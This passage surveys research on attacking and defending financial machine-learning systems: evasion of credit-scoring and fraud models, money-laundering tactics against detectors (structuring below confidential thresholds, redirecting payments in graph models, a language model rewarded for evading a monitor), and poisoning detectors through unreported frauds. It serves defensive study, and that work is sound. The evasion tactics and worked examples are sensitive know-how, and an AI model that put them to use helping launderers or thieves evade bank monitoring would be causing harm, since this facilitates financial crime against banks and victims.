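The age data do give some evidence about cost. Fursov and colleagues added a single payment to each Age 1 history and tested upper limits on its size from 300 to 100,000 units of an unnamed currency. The payment changed 80% to 91% of predictions when the limit was 1,000 or less, and 95% to 99% when it was higher. They conclude that the amount made no difference and that the network relied mostly on the merchant code. Larger limits did help a little, but the payment changed most predictions even at the smallest limit.

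However, the same attack with four payments changed only 53% of predictions in the main test on this dataset. The single-payment test probably used an easier setting, such as full access to the target. A model that predicts default might also respond more to amounts than one that predicts age, since large debts and regular salaries are better predictors of repayment than of age.

### How plausible the added payments are

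An analyst can't easily judge whether a sequence of merchant codes looks natural, so the team calculated three measures:

- The diversity rate is the number of different codes an attack adds, divided by the number of codes in the data.
- The repetition rate is the share of added payments whose code already appears in the client's history.
- Perplexity is P(x)^(−1/n), where P(x) is the probability a language model assigns to a sequence of n payments. If the model gives each payment a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A lower value means a more predictable sequence.

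The table shows the results for Age 1, with payments chosen at random for comparison.

| Source of the changed payments | Diversity | Repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, every code equally likely | 0.99 | 0.47 | 7.49 |
| Random, common codes more likely | 0.37 | 0.99 | 3.02 |
| Sampling Fool, appended | 0.77 | 0.58 | 6.01 |
| FGSM, appended | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.76 |

Appended FGSM changed the most predictions on Scoring but produced the least natural transaction histories. It used only about 15 of the 187 merchant codes and seldom chose a type of shop the client had visited before, and its payments had a higher perplexity than random ones. Sampling Fool's histories looked more natural, but its six appended payments changed only 27% of the Scoring predictions, about half as many as Appended FGSM.

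The measures can give conflicting results about how realistic an attack is. Fursov and colleagues treat high diversity as a sign that an attack is hard to spot, but choosing codes without regard to how common they are gives the highest diversity. A high repetition rate suggests realistic transactions for an ordinary customer but is less informative for someone who has just moved house. None of the three measures accounts for whether the client could have been at the shop at the time of the payment.

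### Training and detection

The team tried adversarial training on Age 2, adding about 15,000 altered histories to the training data. Most attacks then changed far fewer predictions, but Sampling Fool still worked to some extent. The team again measured how often predictions stayed the same, so the improvement doesn't show that the network classified clients more accurately. A network that ignored every new payment would score perfectly on this measure but miss a borrower who had just lost their job.

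They also trained a separate GRU to distinguish real histories from altered ones. It detected appended payments with an accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 on all four datasets. Replaced payments were harder to detect. For Sampling Fool, accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.66, not much better than guessing on average. A customer who can only append payments is therefore easier to catch than someone who can rewrite records, such as an insider.

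The detector's high accuracy was measured on equal numbers of real and altered histories. On the Scoring dataset, it was 98.8% accurate against the version of Sampling Fool that appends transactions. Suppose it is right that often for both honest and dishonest customers, and that 100 of 100,000 customers have padded their histories. It would catch about 99 of the 100 but also flag about 1,200 honest customers, so roughly one alarm in 13 would be correct.

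The detector had also learned from examples of the attacks it was tested on. An attacker who expects such a detector could choose more ordinary shops or spread the payments over several months. The experiment doesn't show how much of the attack's effect would remain with these changes.

Breckenridge and colleagues propose defences that don't require examples of attacks. Their system ignored purchases under $10, to stop people from filling the history with tiny ones. They also suggest counting only purchases older than a set age, which would force an attacker to plan ahead. A lender that did this would make less accurate predictions, because it would learn about real financial trouble later.

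### A contest on default histories

Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) organised a contest, described in *Designing an attack-defense game*, in which defenders could respond to attacks, as they normally can. Each bank client's history contained 300 payments, and an attack could change ten of them. The amounts had to stay within the usual range for the type of merchant. About 4% of clients had defaulted.

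The best attack with full access to a GRU lowered the model's area under the ROC curve from about 0.69 to 0.25, so the model usually rated defaulters as safer than people who repaid. Reaching 0.25 took about two weeks of competition. In the later rounds, the ten best attackers faced the ten best defenders without either side seeing the other's models, and the area under the curve fell by only about 0.05 on average.

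After the contest, the team tested selected models against seven attacks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for five of the models, with the result of the most damaging attack in the last column.

| Model | No attack | Attack built on the GRU | Attack built on boosted trees | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 | 0.334 |
| GRU, averaged over random parts of the history | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
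| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Five boosted models combined | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Boosted models with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

Attacks built on one type of model did little damage to the other type. An attack built on the same boosted trees it targeted did about as much damage as the attacks on the GRU, so boosted trees were not inherently safer. The winning team's filter, another boosted model, checked each payment separately and discarded those that looked manipulated. It was trained on a selection of attacks, and none of the seven attacks was designed to get past it.

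The averaged GRU takes the mean of nine predictions, each made from a random 90% of the payments. It resisted every attack on the default data, but on a second dataset, about clients leaving a bank, changing five payments lowered its score from 0.764 to 0.593. The filtered model's score stayed close to 0.80 under the same attack.

Participants in the contest could replace old payments, which a borrower can't do, and they scored points for making good borrowers look risky as well as for making defaulters look safe. The 0.25 therefore exaggerates what dishonest borrowers could achieve, even with a copy of the model. The small losses in the later rounds are better evidence of the risk to a bank that keeps its model secret. They don't independently confirm the 2021 results, though, because the two papers share an author and the winning attack was a variation on Sampling Fool.

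### The large payment models

The transformers that banks and payment companies described in 2025 and 2026 are much larger than these networks, and the published tests provide little evidence of how they respond to manipulation. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested how Revolut's model performs when a customer's latest events arrive late. They removed events from a window long enough to cover 99.9% of delays. Precision and recall for fraud fell by no more than 0.2%, and the credit-scoring measures by no more than 0.9%. These results suggest that the model tolerates late data, but the test did not cover customers who add carefully chosen payments.

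Nubank uses a transformer to help make credit decisions for more than 100 million users. Braithwaite and colleagues found that its advantage over the older model lasted for six months after the training period. The bank also monitors incoming data for changes in amounts, descriptions and spending patterns. This monitoring might reveal thousands of customers using the same trick, but it's unlikely to detect six odd purchases by one borrower.

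Both banks combine the payment history with other information, which should limit what extra payments can do. In a Nubank test, the history alone predicted default less well than the 291 conventional features alone, which include credit bureau scores and some figures derived from payments. Adding profile data to Revolut's smallest model, which otherwise used only events, raised its fraud recall by 85.6% and precision by 46.8%. The profile includes a customer's plan and account milestones, which a few purchases wouldn't change.

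Visa's *TransactionGPT* (2025) was trained on billions of transactions and, like *TREASURE*, models a customer's payments in sequence. Good results on ordinary data don't show how such a model responds when someone chooses the next payment to mislead it. The live trial by Han and colleagues at Ant International comes closer, because real fraudsters were trying to get payments through. But the trial measured losses and can't show whether any fraudsters had adapted to the new model. The 2026 benchmark by Zeng and colleagues tests models that use tabular data, so it doesn't show how sequence models respond to misleading payments.

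Longer transaction histories might make the large models harder to fool. They had that effect in 2021 on data about clients leaving, but that result comes from one dataset and a small network. A useful test would add affordable payments to the histories of refused applicants, keep their other information fixed, and count how many are then approved.

Revolut's model has a more basic weakness in anti-money-laundering, where it scored 47.1% below the bank's existing system on a measure that favours precision over recall. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the model processing each customer's history separately, while the existing system also uses links between customers.

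## Money laundering: splitting and rerouting payments

Links between customers matter in detecting money laundering because it usually involves several accounts that pay one another. A launderer can try to avoid detection by splitting a large sum into payments too small to raise an alert, or by changing which accounts the money passes through.

### How launderers differ from thieves

A launderer handles money that a criminal already holds, so the launderer can usually wait, unlike an account thief, who has to hurry. If a bank asks questions about one account, the launderer can leave it alone for a month and use others. The launderer may also control the accounts on both sides of a payment.

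Nobody complains about these payments, so the bank may never learn that its model made a mistake, and neither banks nor researchers know how often launderers succeed.

Criminals can also spend dirty money without laundering it. Haak's *To Launder or Not to Launder* (2025) models this choice, including the value of dirty income used directly for consumption and investment. The gain from laundering, before costs, is the difference in value between clean and dirty money, which is smaller than the sum moved. Suppose €100,000 in dirty cash is worth €70,000 to its owner, who can spend it in restaurants but can't openly buy a house with it. Laundering then adds at most €30,000, so it is worthwhile only if payments to mules, fees and the expected loss from a bank freezing the money total less than that.

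### Public and confidential thresholds

The best-known public reporting threshold comes from a 1970 US law that requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large deposits to stay below that figure, a practice known as structuring, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025, *Searching for Smurfs*). To catch structuring, banks set their own alert thresholds, generally below $10,000, and keep them confidential.

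Launderers may prefer to mix criminal cash with the takings of a cash-heavy business, which *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) describes as less risky than structuring. Some of these businesses are exempt from the $10,000 reports. The paper hypothesizes that launderers turned to structured deposits in mule accounts when the pandemic closed such businesses in 2020.

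A launderer who knows a bank's confidential threshold can move money in fewer payments while staying below it. If the bank reviews transfers of €5,000 or more, the launderer can move €60,000 in 13 transfers, rather than the 60 transfers of €1,000 they might otherwise make to be safe. Payments below a threshold can still be noticed. Spar Nord, the Danish bank that Jensen and colleagues studied, also uses other rules and models that may flag smaller payments, and it doesn't flag everything above its thresholds.

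### Testing whether a threshold has leaked

Bank employees sometimes help launderers, so confidential thresholds may leak. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord, a bank with about 440,000 clients where Jensen also worked. If launderers know a threshold, there should be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above it.

To estimate how many payments to expect, the team sorted them into bands by the logarithm of their amount and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold. Near the threshold, the curve gives the counterfactual distribution, meaning the amounts the bank would see if nobody reacted to the threshold. The test adds the excess below the threshold to the shortfall above it:

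ζ = Σ (observed − expected, below) + Σ (expected − observed, above)

Suppose the curve predicts 8.0% of all payments in the band just below the threshold and 6.0% in the band just above, while the bank records 8.6% and 5.7%. Then ζ is the excess of 0.6 below the threshold plus the shortfall of 0.3 above it, or 0.9% of all payments. To allow for chance, the team resampled the payments 10,000 times and took the 5th percentile of the results as a lower limit. A lower limit above zero indicates structuring.

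The team first tried this on simulated payments that resembled two types of real payment at the bank. They split a small share of the payments above the threshold into smaller ones, just over two each on average. The table shows ζ in per cent, with the lower limit in brackets, for the version of the test that looks two bands above the threshold.

| Data | About 50,000 payments | About 250,000 payments |
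|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no structuring | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| Simulated, 0.1% of payments split | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% of payments split | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| Spar Nord, 2019 | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |

When launderers split 0.5% of payments, every version of the test detected it in both sets. At 0.1%, two of the three versions detected it in the larger set and none did in the smaller one. No version found structuring in the bank's real payments. The closest result was in the larger set, with an estimate of 0.12% and a lower limit of −0.01%.

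The simulations probably overstate how sensitive the test was on the bank's smaller set. The simulated amounts follow a log-normal distribution exactly, while real amounts follow it only approximately. The estimate of −3.22% for the smaller set means the curve fitted poorly near the threshold. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of payments raised ζ by about 1.5 points. The same increase in the real data would leave ζ well below zero, and the test would miss it. In the larger set, the estimates were close to zero, so the simulated sensitivity is more believable.

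The bank dropped the threshold for the smaller set in 2020 or 2021, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been keeping their payments below the threshold, some should have stopped once it was gone. The team compared the amounts from the last month under the threshold with those from the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). However, 50,000 payments a year is only about 4,000 a month. With samples of that size, a difference is significant only if the two distributions are about 3 percentage points apart at some amount, so the test would miss structuring on the scale of the simulations.

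A null result can therefore put a rough limit on how much structuring took place just below these thresholds, but it can't prove that nobody knew them, because a launderer might use a leaked threshold for only ten payments among 250,000, or stay well below it. Jensen and colleagues assume that launderers prefer payments close to the threshold because every extra payment costs money, but they didn't test this. A positive result wouldn't prove a leak either, since launderers could find a threshold by trial and error, and honest customers may favour a round amount just below it. In the published summary, Jensen and colleagues say only that the result helps raise confidence in the bank's efforts and cannot prove that those efforts work.

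### How graph neural networks work

Checking payment amounts can't reveal a launderer who sends ordinary amounts through an unusual arrangement of accounts. A graph neural network can analyze that arrangement because it treats each account as a node, or point, and each payment as an edge, or line between two points. In a common laundering pattern called scatter-gather, account A pays B, C and D, and all three then pay E.

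Each account starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In every layer, the network combines an account's numbers with those of the accounts linked to it. A widely used version, GIN, does this with the formula

new hᵢ = MLP((1 + ε) × hᵢ + Σ hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the list for account i, the sum covers its neighbours, ε is a weight that the network learns, and MLP is a small ordinary neural network. Suppose we ignore the MLP, set ε to zero, pass numbers only in the direction of payment, and start with a 1 for A and a 0 for everyone else. After one layer, B, C and D each have a 1. After two layers, E has a 3, because three accounts linked to A have paid it. If D sends its payment to another account, F, then E has a 2 and F has a 1. A launderer can therefore change E's number without touching any payment that A makes.

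Customers often pay the same person repeatedly. In the laundering datasets discussed next, more than half of the linked pairs of accounts have several payments between them, and these make up over 91% of all payments. Networks such as Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA therefore process each payment separately, with its own amount and date, instead of merging all payments between two accounts into a single link.

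### Redirecting illicit payments

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a launderer could fool such a network. The attacker can redirect an illicit payment, but only to another criminal account. The sender, amount and date stay the same, as do all legitimate payments.

They used two synthetic datasets from IBM, in which simulated people and firms, some of them criminals, pay each other. In the first, which Shahbazi and colleagues also used, about 0.1% of transfers are illicit. The second is larger and has half that rate. The first has 1,611 illicit payments in its test period and 6,357 criminal accounts that could receive them, so an attacker has about ten million ways to change a single payment, and more if changes are combined.

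The attack searches through these by temporarily allowing fractions of a payment. If a payment has a 40% chance of redirection and account C has a 75% chance of being the new recipient, it counts as 0.6 of a payment to the original recipient, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to other accounts. This lets the program follow the gradient, while a limit on the total keeps the expected number of redirected payments within the budget. The program then draws 50 sets of whole-payment changes from these probabilities and keeps the one that reduces detection most. The table compares this attack with random redirection, for which the team also kept the most damaging of 50 draws. All falls in PR-AUC are relative, so a fall of 20% would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.48.

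| Network | What the attacker can redirect | Share redirected | Fall under the attack | Fall under random redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-GIN | Illicit payments, to criminal accounts | 5% or less of illicit payments | Under 5% | Slightly less from 2% upwards |
| Multi-GIN | Illicit payments, to criminal accounts | 50% of illicit payments | Up to 20% | Much smaller |
| Multi-PNA | Illicit payments, to criminal accounts | 50% of illicit payments | 3% and 24% | 2% and 4% |
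| Multi-GIN | Any payment, to any account | 10% of all payments | 39% to 70% | 19% to 64% |

A launderer who redirects a few payments gains little, even with perfect knowledge of the model. To do real damage, the launderer has to redirect hundreds of carefully chosen payments. The damage also depends on the network and the data. Multi-PNA lost 3% on the dataset with more laundering but 24% on the one with less. The team attacked only one trained model per dataset in the main experiment, so chance in training could explain some of this variation.

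The unrestricted attack in the last row redirects many more payments, which makes it look far more dangerous. On the first dataset, 10% of all test payments is about 86,000, more than 50 times the number of illicit ones. Most of these payments belong to honest customers, whom a launderer can't control. Heijmans and colleagues call this setting implausible for the same reason. Random redirection did much of the damage in this setting, which suggests that the network performs badly on any heavily scrambled set of payments.

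### Training against redirected payments

The team then continued training Multi-GIN on data in which the attack had redirected 20% of the illicit payments. When the attacker redirected 50% of them in the test, the defended network's PR-AUC fell about as much as the undefended network's had under random redirection. Redirecting 50% did no more damage than redirecting 20%. The defence changed PR-AUC on unaltered data by at most 1.3 percentage points. Training with only 10% of the illicit payments redirected gave weaker protection on the dataset with more laundering. Training against the unrestricted attack lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points.

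These results cover only the type of attack that the team used in training. Heijmans and colleagues say that a network trained only on redirected payments may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or dates.

They also examined which patterns are easiest to hide, using a smaller synthetic network of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. Multi-GIN had to find 11 patterns, and the attacker could redirect any payment. Redirecting 10% of payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%, or to about 88% after adversarial training. The scores for cycles of five and six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%, while the score for scatter-gather fell much less. This is probably because redirecting any one payment breaks a cycle, while a scatter-gather pattern with many middle accounts can lose one and remain recognisable.

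A bank that monitored only the number of two- and three-payment cycles in its data would have a weak defence against such changes. In another version of the attack, the program avoided changing these counts and was still almost as effective, with an average PR-AUC less than one point higher than without this restriction. Monitoring other statistics might work better.

### What this attacker can and cannot do

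The attacker in the IBM experiment knows far more than a real launderer, including the trained model, all the payments it scores and which of them are illicit. The attacker can also use every account that ever sends or receives an illicit payment. A real launderer controls only a small share of such accounts and couldn't safely send money to criminals they don't know.

The launderer also has to be able to use the redirected money. Suppose D receives €5,000 on Monday and pays €5,000 to E on Tuesday. If the attack sends Monday's payment to F, D may no longer have the money for Tuesday's payment, which stays in the data. Heijmans and colleagues don't describe any check on balances or on whether the money still reaches its owner, and a real launderer couldn't make some of the attack's changes.

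In other respects the attacker is too weak, because it can't add payments, open more accounts, change amounts or wait longer between transfers, as a launderer can. The full-knowledge setting, which the paper describes as an upper bound on vulnerability, is therefore an upper bound only for attacks that redirect existing payments.

### Benchmarks with launderers who adapt

IBM's data come from a simulator called AMLWorld, which creates laundering from a fixed list of patterns. A network can score well by learning these patterns and still miss laundering that looks different. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset meant to prevent this. The dataset contains 3,029,170 payments among 47,526 accounts over a year, and 4,641 of the payments (0.15%) are laundering.

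A language model edits groups of illicit payments by inserting intermediate accounts, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts or dates. A separate detection model, the monitor, scores the data before and after each edit. The language model receives a reward of

R = validity + λ × (S before − S after)

where S measures how well the monitor detects the laundering, λ sets how much this counts, and the validity term penalises edits that the program can't carry out. If an edit lowers S from 0.60 to 0.55, the second term is 0.05λ. Over many attempts, the language model learns edits that make laundering harder to detect. The program then places each group among ordinary customers whose usual activity fits its role.

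The table gives average precision for two graph neural networks, both trained on payment data without customer profiles.

| Dataset | Multi-GIN | Multi-PNA |
|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.693 | 0.638 |
| AMLWorld | 0.638 | 0.631 |
| SAML-D | 0.992 | 0.989 |
| TransXion | 0.288 | 0.351 |

The near-perfect scores on SAML-D support the view that networks can learn a simulator's patterns too easily. TransXion was the hardest of the four datasets for both networks. Rarity doesn't explain its difference from AMLWorld, because laundering is slightly more common in TransXion than in the IBM versions that Heijmans and colleagues used. Results for gradient-boosted trees are less consistent. XGBoost's average precision fell from 0.376 on AMLWorld to 0.172 on TransXion, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower on SAML-D than on TransXion. LightGBM, a similar model, ranked payments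 worse than chance on TransXion and AMLSim. XGBoost scored 0.99 on the same measure on AMLSim, so LightGBM's low scores may be due more to its setup than to the data.

The two simulators differ in many ways, so Chen and colleagues also edited only the laundering in AMLWorld and left the rest of the dataset unchanged. This test provides better evidence about the effect of adaptation.

| Version of AMLWorld | Multi-GIN | XGBoost |
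|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| Edited without feedback from a monitor | 0.538 | 0.401 |
| Edited after training against a monitor | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| Edited after training against boosted trees | 0.430 | Not reported |

Feedback from the monitor made laundering harder for both models to detect, but most of Multi-GIN's drop in the third row had already occurred without that feedback. Edits developed against boosted trees hurt Multi-GIN even more, which suggests that a launderer could practise on a different type of model from the bank's. The paper presents each row as a new version of the benchmark, so the detectors apparently trained on edited laundering as well. Heijmans and colleagues, by contrast, kept the network fixed while the attacker changed its inputs.

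Adding customer profiles recovered some of the lost performance, raising Multi-GIN's average precision on TransXion from 0.288 to 0.317 and Multi-PNA's from 0.351 to 0.375. A profile can show that payments typical of a wholesaler don't fit a student. The gains are modest, perhaps because the program had already matched each illicit role to a plausible customer. Launderers who recruit suitable mules try to do the same, but they have to find and pay these people.

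### Gangs that add fake nodes

Heijmans and colleagues left adding new accounts to future work. An earlier paper, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024), tested this kind of attack on other forms of fraud. It simulated gangs that add nodes to a network so that a detector classifies the gang's existing frauds as genuine. The nodes were news articles shared on Twitter, reviews on Yelp or medical insurance claims, and the links joined related items.

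The attacker knew the network and some of the correct labels but not the detector. A program called MonTi generated all the fake nodes and their links together, with GCN, a simple graph network, as the surrogate model. The table shows the percentage of the gangs' frauds that three specialised detectors missed before and after the attack.

| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
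| CARE-GNN | 48 to 88 | 30 to 56 | 16 to 19 |
| PC-GNN | 56 to 89 | 59 to 94 | 16 to 20 |
| GAGA | 22 to 41 | 28 to 30 | 16 to 27 |

The attack had a large effect on news and reviews but a much smaller effect on insurance claims, the closest of the three to banking. When the surrogate was the same type as the detector, the share of insurance frauds that GAGA missed rose to 35%, so knowing more about the target helped the attacker in that case.

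Larger gangs did more damage. On the news data, attacks by the smallest gangs raised the share of frauds that CARE-GNN missed from 48% to 59%, while attacks by the largest raised it from 55% to 99%. Choi and colleagues conclude that detectors are especially vulnerable to large groups. But they measured a gang's size by its frauds plus everything directly linked to them, and they let larger gangs add more fake nodes, up to a limit, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of adding more fake nodes.

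These figures shouldn't be applied to bank accounts. A fake review costs little, while a new account needs a person or company that can pass the bank's checks. Links in the experiment also have no direction, and the attacker can attach a fake node to nearby nodes outside the gang. A launderer can send money to a stranger but can't make the stranger send money back. The suggested defences include looking for groups of connected frauds and training on simulated gangs. They seem relevant to laundering, but the team didn't test them.

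### What one bank can't see

The detectors in the IBM experiments could use payments from every bank in the simulation. A real bank has only its own customers' payments, which helps launderers. Suppose a source at Bank A pays six people at the same bank. Each sends the money to a different person at Bank B, and those six all pay one company there. Bank A sees a customer paying six people, as many employers do, and Bank B sees six customers paying the same company, as customers of many shops do. Only someone with both banks' records can see that the money went from the source to the company.

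*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way for two institutions to find such connections without exchanging their full records. For each account, Bank A lists the payments to Bank B that it can trace back to that account. Bank B lists the payments from Bank A that it can trace forward to each of its own accounts. If a list at one bank closely matches a list at the other, the two accounts may be the start and end of a laundering scheme. The method measures the match by dividing the number of payments on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of six payments each, with five in common, have a similarity of 5/7, or 0.71.

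Comparing every pair of lists would take too long and would reveal too much. Each bank instead converts its lists into short codes, in such a way that similar lists are likely to share a code. One bank sends its codes in a compressed form that lets the other check whether a particular code is present. If each list has K codes, each built from r values, two lists with similarity s share at least one code with probability

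1 − (1 − sʳ)ᴷ

With r = 4 and K = 100, the probability of a match is about 92% for a similarity of 0.4 but only 1% for a similarity of 0.1. The banks reveal more about an account only after a match.

Tian and colleagues tested a version of this method on real payments between Alipay, the Chinese payment platform, and E-Commerce Bank. After cleaning, the data contained about 49 million accounts and 34 million payments. The team checked 100 randomly chosen groups that the method had flagged. In 59 of them, more than half of the accounts were known to be illicit. Another 39 contained at least one illicit account, and the team classed the other two as not involved in laundering.

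The method clearly finds groups that deserve attention, but the check relied on accounts that someone had already reported, so it doesn't show how many of them the two institutions would have missed on their own. The team also kept the total number of flagged groups confidential and didn't estimate how many laundering groups in the real data the method missed.

Shared detection would make it less useful for a launderer to move money between participating banks. At present, each move hides part of the route from the bank the money leaves, but banks that compare records could match the payments. The launderer would have to use institutions that don't participate, or turn to cash and property, which may cost more or take longer. Knowing one bank's thresholds would also help less if another bank's records could expose the same money. The experiments did not test a launderer who knew about the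 matching and tried to avoid it.

Some of the money would probably go elsewhere. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* summarises research by Colella, Maskus and Peri (2025) on stricter rules in offshore financial centres. When enforcement concentrated on offshore or financial channels, illicit money could reappear at home in small front companies and real estate. The research didn't study data sharing between banks, but a similar shift would make a shared detection system look more successful than it was, because the payments would disappear from its data while the laundering continued.

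## Corrupting the model through its training data

If a fraudulent payment gets past a detection model and nobody reports it, the bank stores it as legitimate and may use it to train the next version of the model. A thief who evades the model can therefore corrupt the next version's training data without doing anything more.

### How a missed fraud moves the cut-off

Suppose a simple model judges transfers only by amount. Each time the bank trains it, the cut-off is set halfway between the largest payment labelled legitimate and the smallest labelled fraud. At first these are €400 and €1,200, so the cut-off is €800. A thief sends €700 from a stolen account, and the payment passes. If the customer hasn't reported it by the next training round, €700 becomes the largest payment labelled legitimate and the cut-off rises to €950.

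| Training round | Largest "legitimate" payment | Smallest known fraud | Cut-off | Thief's next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €400 | €1,200 | €800 | €700 |
| 2 | €700 | €1,200 | €950 | €900 |
| 3 | €900 | €1,200 | €1,050 | €1,000 |
| 4 | €1,000 | €1,200 | €1,100 | €1,080 |

The four payments bring in €3,680, compared with €2,800 for four payments of €700. The cut-off rises by less each time because the known fraud at €1,200 limits how far it can rise. But if the customer disputes the first payment before the second round, €700 becomes the smallest known fraud and the cut-off drops to €550.

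A missed fraud also changes the victim's payment history, even if the bank never retrains the model. If the victim made ten payments averaging €200 in the past month, an undetected €700 payment raises the mean to about €245. A later payment of €900 is then €655 above the mean instead of €700, and if it goes to the same account, the payee is no longer new.

### Who assigns the labels

Textbook poisoning attacks usually assume a more powerful attacker. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many methods use label flipping, in which the attacker directly changes the recorded answers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, cites a test on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%. The test apparently comes from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), which used a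 random forest.

An attacker would need access to the training data to corrupt the model this way, and a thief outside the bank doesn't have it. The bank labels payments using disputes and investigations, and treats a payment as legitimate if nobody complains. The thief can get a fraudulent payment labeled legitimate only if both the model and the customer overlook it. Malware authors face a similar limit. They can release a harmful file, but according to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), they can hardly influence its label, because security companies normally check each file with several antivirus programs.

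In a 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues doubted that criminals could poison a fraud model. They argued that payment systems process so many transactions a day that adding enough frauds to affect training would be "incredibly complex", even for many fraudsters working in parallel.

### Thirty victims over two months

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested the whole loop on transfers from an Italian bank. They trained six detectors on data from 2014–15 and the thief's surrogate model on data from 2012–13, after adding synthetic frauds to both. Each simulated attack lasted two months and targeted 30 customers whose accounts the thief could watch and use. If the detector flagged one of the thief's payments, the bank froze that customer's account.

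The thief imitated each victim's usual payment amounts and times and tested every payment on the surrogate, much as in the evasion experiment by Carminati and colleagues. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten payments. After each retraining, the thief tried larger amounts. The most aggressive strategy aimed to raise the amounts by 175% a round, and the most cautious by 75%.

The black-box thief knew only some of the victims' past payments, while the grey-box thief also knew the model's features and the retraining schedule. However, the team let the black-box thief compute aggregated features the same way the bank did, which narrowed the difference between the two.

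Without full knowledge, the thief took an average of €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or about €1,400 to €13,000 per victim, depending on the detector and strategy. The bank eventually froze the accounts of 53% to 91% of victims, which the paper describes as detecting 55% to 91% of attacks. The attacks were still profitable because the thief kept stealing from the remaining victims. The white-box thief, who had full knowledge, was never detected and took between €213,026 and €1,029,231.

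Retraining the bank's detectors every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference overall. The main exception was the white-box attack on a neural network, where weekly retraining raised the amount stolen from about €460,000–€555,000 to €729,000–€914,000.

### How much of the theft came from poisoning

Paladini and colleagues conclude that missed frauds gradually accustomed the detectors to the thief's behaviour. They didn't test the same attack on a detector that never retrains, so it's unclear how much of the theft depended on poisoning. The surrogate alone may have found many payments that would have passed anyway, and each successful fraud also changed the victim's history.

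Poisoned records made up only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transactions in the black-box and grey-box attacks, or roughly 55 to 115 payments among 476,000. Flipping 5% of the labels in a dataset of that size would mean changing nearly 24,000. The detectors gave recent payments more weight, multiplying each by e^(−t/4,380), where t is its age in hours, so a payment from two weeks ago counts for 0.93 and one from six months ago for 0.37. It would still be surprising if so few payments moved the boundary for all customers. They could more easily have changed the features of the 30 victims. The small effect of the retraining schedule also supports this explanation, since faster retraining should have helped a thief who relied on a changing model.

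The experiment shows that a patient thief can keep stealing from a bank that retrains its model on missed frauds. It doesn't show that the retraining makes this possible, so it doesn't refute the doubts of Lunghi and colleagues.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022) reported stronger attacks on 15 victims and eight types of detector. In the grey-box case, detection rates ranged from 0% to 50%. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, the thief stole between about €975,000 and €2.5 million in total through transfers to Italian accounts, or €65,000 to €167,000 per victim. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, yielded only about €70,000 to €175,000 in total. The thesis came from the same research group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

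*Feature-Context Consistency* (October 2026) measured how much contamination a detector can tolerate. Its detector looks for attacks in networks of linked accounts and learns only from accounts assumed to be legitimate, so the team mixed known frauds into that training data. On XBlock, a blockchain dataset, detection of one camouflage attack fell from 80.5% to 39.0% when frauds made up 10% of the training data. False alarms also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%, so much of the lost detection probably came from a cut-off that had become too lenient. Detection didn't fall when frauds made up 0.8%, the share reached by adding each available fraud once. On Reddit data, detection of the same attack barely changed even at 10%, and three other attacks remained easy to detect on both datasets. The team added existing frauds in bulk, and a thief who chose each record carefully might need fewer.

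None of this work documents a real case of a criminal deliberately poisoning a bank's model. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the evidence would be payments the bank had recorded as legitimate.

### Training on simulated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that prepares the detector for these payments before an attack. The bank takes random legitimate transfers and changes what a thief usually can't copy, such as the payee's account and the internet connection, while leaving the amount and time unchanged. In one example, a customer's €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a €3,100 transfer to a Spanish account, made over a different connection. The bank keeps only the altered transfers that fool its current model, labels them as fraud and retrains the model.

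The table shows the average theft in thousands of euros across the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The support vector machine places its boundary as far as it can from both classes, like the cut-off in the invented example. The outlier filter removes unusual records from the training data.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, outlier filter | Black-box, simulated frauds | White-box, no defence | White-box, simulated frauds |
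|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 55 | 68 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Random forest with anomaly detection | 53 | 56 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 187 | 243 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Neural network | 267 | 297 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 250 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 322 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

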